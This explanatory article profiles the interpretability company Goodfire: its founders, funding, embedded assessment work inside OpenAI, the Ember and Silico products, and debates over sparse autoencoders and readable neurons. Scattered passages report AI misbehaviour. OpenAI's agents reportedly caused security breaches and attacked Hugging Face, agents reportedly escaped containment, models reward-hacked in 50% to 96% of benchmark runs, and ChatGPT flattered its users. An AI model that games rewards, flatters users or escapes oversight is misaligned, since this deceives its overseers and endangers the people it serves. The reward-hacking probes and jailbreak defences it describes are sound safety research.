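# Goodfire and its founders: Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath

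## The founders, the company's funding and its ties to the large AI labs

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that researches interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and sells tools built on that research. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in 2024. Ho is its chief executive, Balsam its chief technology officer and McGrath its chief scientist. Developers train a chatbot by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs are good enough, rather than by writing the rules it follows, so they have little idea of how it works. Goodfire's products, first Ember and later Silico, let customers inspect and alter such systems.

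Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, an American form of for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. This legal form does not stop the directors from selling the company, and it gives the public no vote. Myra Deng, an early employee, announced Goodfire's first funding round and described the company's purpose as advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems. She also mentioned reducing catastrophic risks (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*).

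### Basic terms

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, called its activation. The word also refers to the whole list of these numbers in a layer while the model processes an input. Researchers search these lists for features, which are patterns that correspond to a concept a person can name, such as sarcasm.

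It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one feature, but many seem not to. One famous neuron in an early image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. If that is right, then, as Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, explains, researchers must untangle the network before they can study it. (Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, now rejects the hypothesis for that image model.)

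The usual tool for untangling activations is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained to approximate them as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It represents a list of activations x as roughly a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature's pattern and each a is its strength. Nearly all the a's are zero for any one input. A probe is a narrower tool, a small classifier that uses activations to predict one property, such as whether a statement is made up.

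### How the founders came to Goodfire

Ho and Balsam came to AI safety from recruitment software. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, Ho started the recruiting company RippleMatch in 2016 after a frustrating job search in his last year at Yale, and spent the next seven years there. Contrary Research calls him RippleMatch's chief executive, while Deng credits him with founding the firm but gives no title. Contrary Research also says in one place that Ho and Balsam formed the company together, but in another that Ho founded it. Both accounts support describing Ho as a founder and Balsam as the founding engineer.

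Balsam's work at RippleMatch was closer to what Goodfire does now. Deng writes that Balsam led RippleMatch's core platform and machine learning teams as the product grew to millions of active users. In 2023 he became the first person there to build AI into the company's products, and found it hard to engineer with a component whose workings he could not inspect. He and Ho left that year. According to Contrary Research, they were convinced that reducing the risks of AI was the most important problem they could work on. Balsam took time off to catch up on the research and then approached Ho about a startup.

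Ho set out the reasoning in December 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. Most organisations working on AI safety outside the big labs were non-profits. Ho argued that for-profit companies could grow far faster and would draw on a different pool of money, so more organisations would end up working on safety. He also thought that startups which solved customers' immediate safety problems would then be able to handle the long-term ones. His argument depends more on this second claim, which is also less certain. It holds only if the problems customers pay to solve today resemble the ones that will matter later. If they differ, a company has to work on what its customers want.

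McGrath supplied the research background. He finished his doctorate in 2016, already expecting AI to become very important, and went on to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Sources describe his role there differently. According to Deng's announcement, he was a senior research scientist who founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team ("mechanistic" interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation itself). Contrary Research says he co-founded the interpretability team. Goodfire's later *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes him as having led a research team. These accounts can all be partly true, since a team may have several founders and one leader, but only the claim that he led a research team is safe to repeat without qualification. While other researchers were mostly asking what a network had learned from people, McGrath and his co-authors extracted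 new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and taught them to a grandmaster.

McGrath left Google in March 2024 and joined South Park Commons, a community for technologists who are deciding what to work on next. He wanted to make interpretability useful by starting a company. He, Ho and Balsam came together because a document he had written matched much of what the other two believed. Contrary Research dates the founding to June 2024. The company worked for months out of a windowless room at South Park Commons, which also invested in it.

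### Investors

Goodfire has announced three rounds of funding.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | not announced |
| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | not announced |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | $1.25 billion |

The announced rounds add up to $207 million, but Bloomberg has reported a total of $209 million. The difference may be due to rounding or to a small sum raised outside those rounds.

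Goodfire raised nearly three quarters of its funding in its last round, the Series B, eighteen months after its first. Lightspeed, Menlo, South Park Commons and Juniper Ventures invested in both the seed round and the Series B. New investors in 2026 included DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

Anthropic, whose Claude models are among those Goodfire's methods are meant to explain, invested in the Series A. It does not appear in the Series B announcement, but the list of investors there ends with "and others", so Anthropic may have invested again.

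### Researchers who joined later

When it raised its Series B, Goodfire had already been recruiting from the AI labs and from universities. Cammarata is the best known of the later hires. At OpenAI, he helped pioneer techniques for probing individual neurons, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Deng's 2024 announcement quoted Cammarata, who was then an outside expert and had not yet joined Goodfire, on the gap between frontier interpretability research and its practical use, and on Goodfire as the best team to close it.

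The others are mostly academics. Atticus Geiger worked at Stanford on ways to test whether a proposed causal explanation of a network is correct. Ekdeep Singh Lubana came from a research post at Harvard, and Jack Merullo from a doctorate at Brown. Leon Bergen is a professor at the University of California, San Diego. People with this training usually expect to publish, so a company that stopped them would find it harder to hire more of them.

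### Ownership, and OpenAI's approach

Goodfire studies models that much larger companies build. It has taken money from one of those companies and now works inside another. Whether it is still independent depends on what "independent" means. It could mean that no AI lab owns or can direct the company, that its income doesn't depend on any one lab, or that it can study important models without a lab's permission. Most people who ask probably also mean the freedom to publish a finding that a lab would prefer to keep quiet.

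Goodfire's ownership raises little concern about its independence from the large AI labs. Anthropic contributed part of a $50 million round led by another investor, and it has no public role in running the company. The two companies are also tied indirectly through Menlo and Lightspeed, which led Goodfire's first two rounds and are large investors in Anthropic. Shared investors don't give Anthropic control of Goodfire, but they are relevant when weighing Goodfire's findings about Claude or its rivals.

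In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire about acquiring it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price discussed was at least four times Goodfire's Series B valuation of a few months earlier. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its own AI agents had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. According to a companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the talks covered an acquisition or a partnership, and Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

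No sale followed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI closely, relays the reported reason, which is that Goodfire's leaders thought the company could be more valuable otherwise. He does not interpret their motives, and the phrase allows two readings. The founders may have meant that Goodfire could do more good working with many labs than belonging to one, or that its shares would be worth more later. Goodfire's public benefit status does not settle which they meant, since it would have permitted a sale. The episode does show that the people who control Goodfire were able and willing to turn down a very large lab.

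### Income

Outsiders can't easily judge how much of Goodfire's revenue comes from AI labs. According to Contrary Research, the company charged developers by usage in 2025, from $0.35 per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) for small models to $1.90 for large ones. Early users included the Japanese internet company Rakuten and two AI safety organisations, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Contrary Research also reported that Ember supported internal evaluation work at several frontier model developers, which it did not name.

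By the Series B, Goodfire had shifted its emphasis to a small number of close partnerships. It named the Arc Institute (a biology research organisation), Mayo Clinic and Microsoft among its partners, and invited a few more "design partners" who wanted custom models. It also said it was looking for partners among teams building frontier systems. Its customers in medicine and biology have no stake in the rivalry between AI labs, and they are its best protection against depending on any of those labs. But with a handful of large partners instead of thousands of small users, Goodfire has to think harder before it publishes something embarrassing about a partner's model.

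### Access, and the work inside OpenAI

Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internal activations, which a chatbot interface does not provide. Goodfire has therefore done much of its public work on open models, which anyone can download. Once Goodfire has a copy, no lab can withdraw its access. For example, it has worked with Ai2, a non-profit institute that releases its training data and methods along with its models. Goodfire used Ai2's open training pipeline to predict changes in a model's behaviour before a full training run, and to trace a loss of safety back to individual training examples.

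In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong contributor testingthewaters praised Goodfire's recent research on neurons but regretted that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to the labs' private models. testingthewaters guesses that at least some of the work would carry over, but Goodfire can find out only if a lab gives it access.

OpenAI did so in November 2026. Two months earlier, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named its first four partners: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. The last three are known mainly for testing and investigating how AI models behave.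 In an embedded assessment, outside researchers examine OpenAI's models from inside the company. Depending on the task, they can see checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the staff responsible.

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's text, which Mowshowitz quotes, the main objective is monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment, which means trying to make a model pursue what its developers intend. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on.

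Mowshowitz writes that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. A comparison with METR supports his view. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire has been given an objective, and its findings are for readers inside OpenAI. Its work also includes debugging, which differs from assessment because someone who helps to repair a training run has an interest in it looking repaired, and is badly placed to tell the public if the repair failed.

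Tomek Korbak raised a more general objection to the programme, writing on X that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety employees the company later fired. OpenAI replied to such criticism that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

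Ho argued in 2023 that a for-profit company could reach long-term safety problems by solving paying customers' immediate ones. By that reasoning, a job inside OpenAI, close to the largest training runs in the industry, shows that Goodfire's plan is working, and it may well do more for safety than another critical report from outside. This defends Goodfire as a useful supplier to OpenAI but doesn't make it an independent auditor, and the published description of the task fits a supplier better.

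### Freedom to publish

The promise to publish separates the arrangement from ordinary consulting. All four assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information, NPR reported. OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosure periods, conflict-of-interest declarations and a way to resolve disputes. OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among seven principles for outside assessors. Such delays are normal in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. Redaction is the more serious restriction, because OpenAI decides what counts as confidential in an assessment of its own work.

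Apollo Research, which has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, negotiated specific protections against misuse of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that an employee told the team, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise set out in advance what the company expects to publish from its six-week pilot and the conditions under which its staff will work.

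OpenAI's commitment about Goodfire is looser. It refers to "learnings and findings", so a company can meet it by publishing a paper on a new method that reveals nothing unwelcome about the model tested. A stronger sign of independence would be a published result that OpenAI had reason to dislike, or a plain statement of what Goodfire had to leave out.

Even detailed terms may not give assessors enough access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, possibly too much for the team to determine whether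 the models can act against users. Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to do so.

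## Goodfire's products, from Ember to Silico

Goodfire's first product was a chat window that let people adjust the concepts, or features, inside a language model. The company released a preview in September 2024 that used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Users could see which features had most influenced a reply and turn them up or down to change the reply, a technique researchers call steering.

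Ember followed in December 2024. It offered the same controls through an API, so developers could use them from their own programs, and it covered Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Developers could also use Ember to read a model's features without changing the model. In one demonstration, Goodfire classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy using just three features, one of them "gradual improvement". In January 2025 the company published the sparse autoencoders behind Ember for anyone to download.

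### How the steering worked

McGrath (2024), in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, describes how Goodfire built the preview. Ember used broadly the same method.

Goodfire first ran a large public set of chatbot conversations through the model and recorded each token's activations at one layer partway through. Ordinary web text also yielded interesting features, but they were less useful for steering a chatbot. McGrath guessed that many influential features appear on the special markers that structure a conversation, which web pages lack.

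The company then trained a sparse autoencoder on these lists. One half of it, the encoder, takes a list of activations x and computes a strength a for every feature in the dictionary, setting any negative result to zero. The other half, the decoder, adds up the patterns d at those strengths, plus a constant, to produce a copy x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make this loss as small as possible:

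L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and the copy. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Goodfire chose β by trial and error. A larger β leaves fewer features active but makes the copy worse. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, about 91 features were active at a time in the smaller model and 121 in the larger.

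The features had no names at this stage, so Goodfire showed Claude passages that activated a feature at various strengths and asked what they had in common. Goodfire then checked whether a language model could use Claude's label to distinguish passages that activated the feature from passages that didn't. The labels were least reliable for many of the most influential features. These often activate on punctuation or special markers, and Claude tended to describe the marker instead of the information the model was storing there.

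To steer, the software changed a feature's strength and passed the altered activations on to the remaining layers:

new x = x + (new strength − old strength) × d

The part of x that the autoencoder had not captured stayed the same. Users could also block a feature by setting its strength below zero.

As a made-up example, suppose a layer has only two neurons and x is (2.5, 3.1). The dictionary holds three features, formality (1, 0), pirate speech (0, 1) and astronomy (0.6, 0.8). β is 0.1 and the constant is zero. Astronomy alone, at strength 4, gives the copy (2.4, 3.2). The error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the penalty is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the loss is 0.42. Formality at 2.5 and pirate speech at 3.1 would copy x perfectly, but the penalty, and so the loss, would be 0.1 × 5.6 = 0.56. Training therefore favours the description with one feature, despite its small error. To make the model talk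 like a pirate, a user raises pirate speech from 0 to 2. This adds 2 × (0, 1) to x, making it (2.5, 5.1).

### The limits of steering

In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire describes asking the model about the Andromeda galaxy while raising the strength of a pirate feature. At a strength of 0.4 a few pirate phrases appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were. Goodfire used Claude to grade the answers for coherence and pirate style, and Claude gave high marks throughout, so automatic scores of this kind can miss serious factual errors.

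Steering was also unpredictable. McGrath reported that some features worked reliably while others that looked very similar did little or nothing. He suspected that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so changing one layer misses most of the concept. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, but suppressing it often took several, because the autoencoder had learned near-duplicates. This matters for safety work, which usually aims to suppress a behaviour. Ember's two uses also favoured different dictionaries, since smaller, sparser ones suited steering while larger ones were likely to be better for classifying text.

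When Goodfire launched Ember, it said the product could help defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. According to the announcement, detecting a jailbreak and then amplifying the model's refusal feature made the model much more robust "without affecting performance, latency or cost". O’Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, also found that amplifying refusal features made a model harder to jailbreak, but that doing so reduced its general capabilities. Both results could be right, because Goodfire amplified the feature only when it detected a jailbreak, though its result would then depend largely on the detector.

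In August 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* podcast, Balsam offered an explanation for Ember's erratic steering. He recalled that too little steering had no effect and too much produced gibberish, with a "sweet spot" between them. He now thinks Ember ignored the shape in which models store related concepts. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle. A straight push from Monday towards Friday cuts through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day. He said that following the curve works much better and has let Goodfire control properties of generated proteins that it had long struggled to steer.

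Balsam also described a success with a single neuron. If someone has had four drinks and everyone else has had eight, and they ask whether they should therefore be the one to drive home, language models tend to say yes. A Goodfire researcher found a neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough, and turning it up corrected the answer without side effects. Balsam still called steering "cheating" as a solution. He said it is good proof that a mechanism matters but doesn't generalise, and that he would rather train a model in which the neuron worked properly from the start.

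### Conditions for releasing Ember

On the day Ember launched, McGrath published *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, which listed three precautions the company had taken before release. Goodfire had removed features linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It filtered what users typed and what the model returned. Safety researchers who wanted the removed features had to apply to Goodfire, which would assess each request.

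The filtering removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model, though these figures include inactive features. Goodfire argued that publishing autoencoders for such models would not meaningfully increase risks such as biological attacks, because the models were not capable enough. It committed to developing safety evaluations as it moved to stronger systems, and to basing a "Responsible Scaling Plan" on those evaluations. Its argument about risk was reasonable for Llama in 2024, but it doesn't apply to the models Goodfire works with now.

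### From Ember to Silico

By April 2025 Goodfire was using the name Ember for a platform covering many kinds of model. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced an offshoot that let people edit images by directly changing an image model's activations.

Goodfire no longer offers Ember in its original form. It deprecated the demo and the API in February 2026, and by September its website listed only Silico as a product. The autoencoders are still available, and visitors can browse the features of the larger one on Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page.

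Ember gave developers controls for somebody else's finished model. In 2026 Goodfire turned to its replacement, Silico, which it calls a "model design environment", a workspace where a team trains and debugs its own model. *Build AI models the way you write software*, an early Goodfire page for Silico, describes checks for undertrained parts of a model and for predictions that rest on quirks of the data instead of real understanding. At that stage customers had to request access.

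Silico went on general sale in the summer of 2026, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. A user asks a research question, and AI agents propose explanations, run experiments and report back. The user can inspect the code behind each result. Balsam compared the user to a professor supervising a hundred graduate students.

A subscription cost $1,000 a month at launch, with the first two months at half price. Balsam said this included enough credit for roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week. Customers can spend the credit on computing time or connect their own machines at no extra charge. Goodfire offers grants to researchers in AI safety and the life sciences. Verdantix, a research firm, lists a macOS download for individuals and an enterprise version that runs on a team's own infrastructure. Goodfire still sends its researchers to work with large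 customers, on contracts that can reach seven figures.

Balsam said that Goodfire's staff had used Silico in a one-day hackathon to build leading classifiers of biological risk for protein models, and that the company had removed half the parameters of some robotics and biology models without loss of performance. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, described a user whose language model had begun starting every answer with the same token during training. Editing the weights restored variety without a new training run. Buyers would most like to see a fair comparison with an ordinary coding agent, which costs far less. Balsam said users find that Silico has much better research judgement, and that he hopes to find ways to measure the difference.

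Silico also needs stricter controls than Ember, because its agents can operate clusters of powerful chips. The agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Goodfire adds its own safeguards, including monitors that read activations. Balsam sees no harm in letting a customer remove the refusal mechanism from a model with 8 billion parameters, but would not allow it for a highly capable agent with trillions. Customers who want to do cybersecurity research have to talk to Goodfire first.

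### Research agents and very large models

Silico grew out of tools that Goodfire built for itself. Balsam and his colleagues Mark Bissell and Michael Byun wrote about them in *You and Your Research Agent* in October 2025, after several months of using agents for interpretability research. The article discusses how running experiments differs from writing software and where agents still fall short. The three also released a tool that lets an agent work in a Jupyter notebook, where many scientists write code and view its results step by step.

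Balsam thinks interpretability suits agents because it is largely a matter of forming and testing guesses about a system too complex for one person to hold in mind. He warned on the podcast that an agent can do brilliant work and still miss a detail that invalidates the result, so he thinks debugging is the skill most worth learning.

The other engineering problem is size. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which Michael Anderson, Byun and Tucker Fross wrote in early 2026, explains how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. An autoencoder for a model this large needs billions of examples. The engineers modified SGLang, a program for running large models quickly, to copy activations to a holding area without delaying the model. They also fed the model existing text, which it can process many tokens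 at a time, instead of having it generate new text one token at a time.

A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten such machines could process three billion tokens in about six hours, compared with most of a week using a simpler method. The compressed activations from a single layer took up about 33 terabytes. Goodfire trained an autoencoder on them and used it to steer the model's written reasoning as the model generated it. This showed that interpretability isn't limited to toy models, an old complaint about the field, but working with a larger model doesn't make steering more reliable.

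### Monitoring for reward hacking

The evidence for Goodfire's methods is stronger for reading models than for changing them. A monitor doesn't change the model's answers, so its errors don't make them worse. Balsam said that Google and Anthropic already use probes as safeguards.

Goodfire's most ambitious monitoring study, *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026), is about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Leon Bergen and colleagues, with McGrath among the senior authors, tested three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks. Between 50% and 96% of runs involved reward hacking, depending on the model and benchmark.

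Those rates depend on a broad definition of the behaviour. It included copying solutions from memory against instructions, which is plainly cheating, but also reasoning about hidden tests and recognising that a task was an evaluation. A stricter definition would presumably give lower rates.

To find an internal sign of hacking, the researchers took the average activations for one group of simple, artificial code examples and subtracted the average for a contrasting group. This gave them a single direction, and a probe can score new activations by how far they point that way. To check what the direction represented, they looked for internet text that activated it most strongly. One such passage was about manufacturers designing processors to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. The code examples contained nothing of that sort, so the direction seems to track a general idea of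 gaming a measure. In this sense models "know" that they are cheating, but this doesn't imply that they are aware of it.

Goodfire mainly compared its probes with a second language model that reads the first one's written reasoning. It reports that the probes caught cases that such monitors missed and generalised well beyond their training data. The probes should also need much less computation, since a probe does only a little arithmetic on numbers that the model has already computed, while a second model has to read everything the agent writes.

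High detection rates are easy to achieve on these benchmarks, however. If 96% of runs involve hacking, a probe that flags every run will be right 96% of the time. Only the other 4% can show how often a probe flags runs without hacking, and a developer monitoring millions of runs needs to know that rate before acting on the flags.

Other researchers have found limits to the approach. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong contributor trained a very small model on arithmetic problems with deliberately flawed marking. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as string searches. The model had learned only crude tricks, so the experiment is limited evidence about subtle hacking, where probes would be most valuable. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied agents in simulated household and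 shopping tasks, and concluded that activations alone are not enough to reduce reward hacking and that a monitor must also consider the situation, including whether the task offers a way to cheat.

Goodfire suggests using the alarms to pause a run while a hack is in progress, and to find faulty or impossible tasks that encourage cheating so that developers can fix them before training continues. In both cases a person can check what the model did before changing anything, so a false alarm wastes some time but the model does not learn from it.

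## The founders' case for interpretability, premise by premise

The founders' argument for interpretability has four premises: companies deploy powerful models that nobody understands; neural networks contain structure that people can find; people can use what they find to fix models and to learn from them; and researchers can make enough progress before models become much more capable.

None of the founders lays out the case in quite this form. Ho comes closest, in Goodfire's July 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* and in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Balsam and McGrath gave their version in May 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability*.

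The three founders stress different things. Ho talks mostly about control and a deadline, and wants engineers to debug a model much as they debug ordinary software. Balsam is more interested in models that already surpass people in one narrow field, such as genomics. McGrath thinks researchers should spend time just looking at what activations do, as early astronomers looked at the stars, because this will lead to better methods.

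### Companies deploy models that nobody understands

Ho's main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. The chatbot began to flatter its users extravagantly, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem became clear only when users reported it. Ho argues that the company's methods gave it little insight into what it was changing inside the model.

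The example is weaker than it looks. Ho notes that OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt "off" before its release. He suggests that better tools might have turned their unease into evidence that was harder to overrule, but OpenAI could also have listened to its testers. In the Sequoia interview, Ho explained the flattery without looking inside a network, saying that people like it, so training on their preferences rewards it.

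He has a better example in an experiment by Owain Evans's research group, which trained a model on computer code with security flaws. The model began praising Hitler and talking about enslaving humanity, which developers could hardly have predicted from reading the code. The events of summer 2026 also support Ho. AI agents built by leading companies escaped containment, often without the companies' knowledge, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

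Roelof Botha, one of the Sequoia interviewers, objected that people made good use of medicines and engines long before they understood the science. Ho agreed. Steam engines started the Industrial Revolution before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, but they also blew up, and the theory later made them safer. He is therefore making a fairly modest claim, that AI companies should look inside their models as well as test them, just as drug companies study how a drug acts in the body as well as run trials. That is hard to dispute, provided models contain something people can interpret.

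### Networks contain structure that people can find

Neuroscientists work hard to get any signal from a single brain cell. Ho points out that interpretability researchers can read every number in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. They have already found some structure in networks. Goodfire recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation.

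Such cases show that networks have some readable structure, but not how much. In 2025 the founders' evidence that such structure was widespread came largely from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Balsam called an SAE a window through which researchers can see only some things. McGrath said that an SAE captures only part of the model's computation, and that the label researchers give a feature may be wrong. He added that SAEs make a strong assumption, that every feature is a straight direction in the space of activations.

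In October 2026 Cammarata went further and argued that researchers had never needed to untangle the network. His essay returns to InceptionV1, the image model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. When he and his colleagues first studied its last layer, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. He later applied architectural changes that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. With the same training data and a model of the same size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

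He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks overlap unrelated concepts when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have done this the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. He now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

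Cammarata attributes most of the remaining muddle to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate unit. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimated that roughly 90% of these units had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. He could not yet explain the other 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and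 warns readers not to rely on the figures too heavily.

### The reaction, and a second study

Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Altman praised the essay and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Specialists at other institutions were less enthusiastic, according to Newsroom America. Chris Potts of Stanford said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed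 the overall picture.

Goodfire has since partly answered Potts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), which McGrath and Cammarata co-authored, reports detailed measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the test was easy because the comparison was with random text.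 In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire left the model's always-on shared expert untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%, which makes the headline result look less impressive. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

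inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each family of ordinary models (those without experts), the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, but the number rose. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token and the largest about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear label, nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts.

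This is close to Hilton's objection, which Goodfire has not answered. Knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't tell a researcher how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a lie or a plan. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken the claims too far.

Evidence from outside Goodfire is encouraging on the narrower question of whether single neurons make sense. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, based on research done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fired on questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. It contributed the word "John" to both answers, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the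 cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

All of these results depend on the texts researchers give the model. testingthewaters would like to see the neuron methods tested on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Those are fair tests, since the reason for looking inside a model is to predict what it will do in untested situations.

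### What the neuron results mean for sparse autoencoders

Goodfire built Ember on SAEs because researchers believed that individual neurons mixed several concepts. In the Sequoia interview, Ho said that superposition "was real" and listed "mostly resolving" it among the field's key achievements. Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that made the idea famous, and that researchers who train SAEs usually end up ignoring the original network. The neuron results therefore strengthen Ho's premise that networks are readable while weakening his original evidence for it.

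Ember's features still worked after Cammarata published, and a dictionary of directions can be useful for steering or classifying text whether or not the neurons are readable. But an SAE for a very large model is expensive to train, and that expense is harder to justify if researchers can read the neurons directly. Working with neurons also avoids McGrath's first gap, between the model and an approximation of it. A smaller gap remains whenever researchers discard weak activations, and the 2.9% rise in loss is one measure of it.

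### People can use what they find

Ho expects interpretability to help people audit, debug and edit models, and to learn new science from them. In the Sequoia interview, he said that Goodfire could steer a model in certain situations but hadn't "quite cracked" precise edits without side effects.

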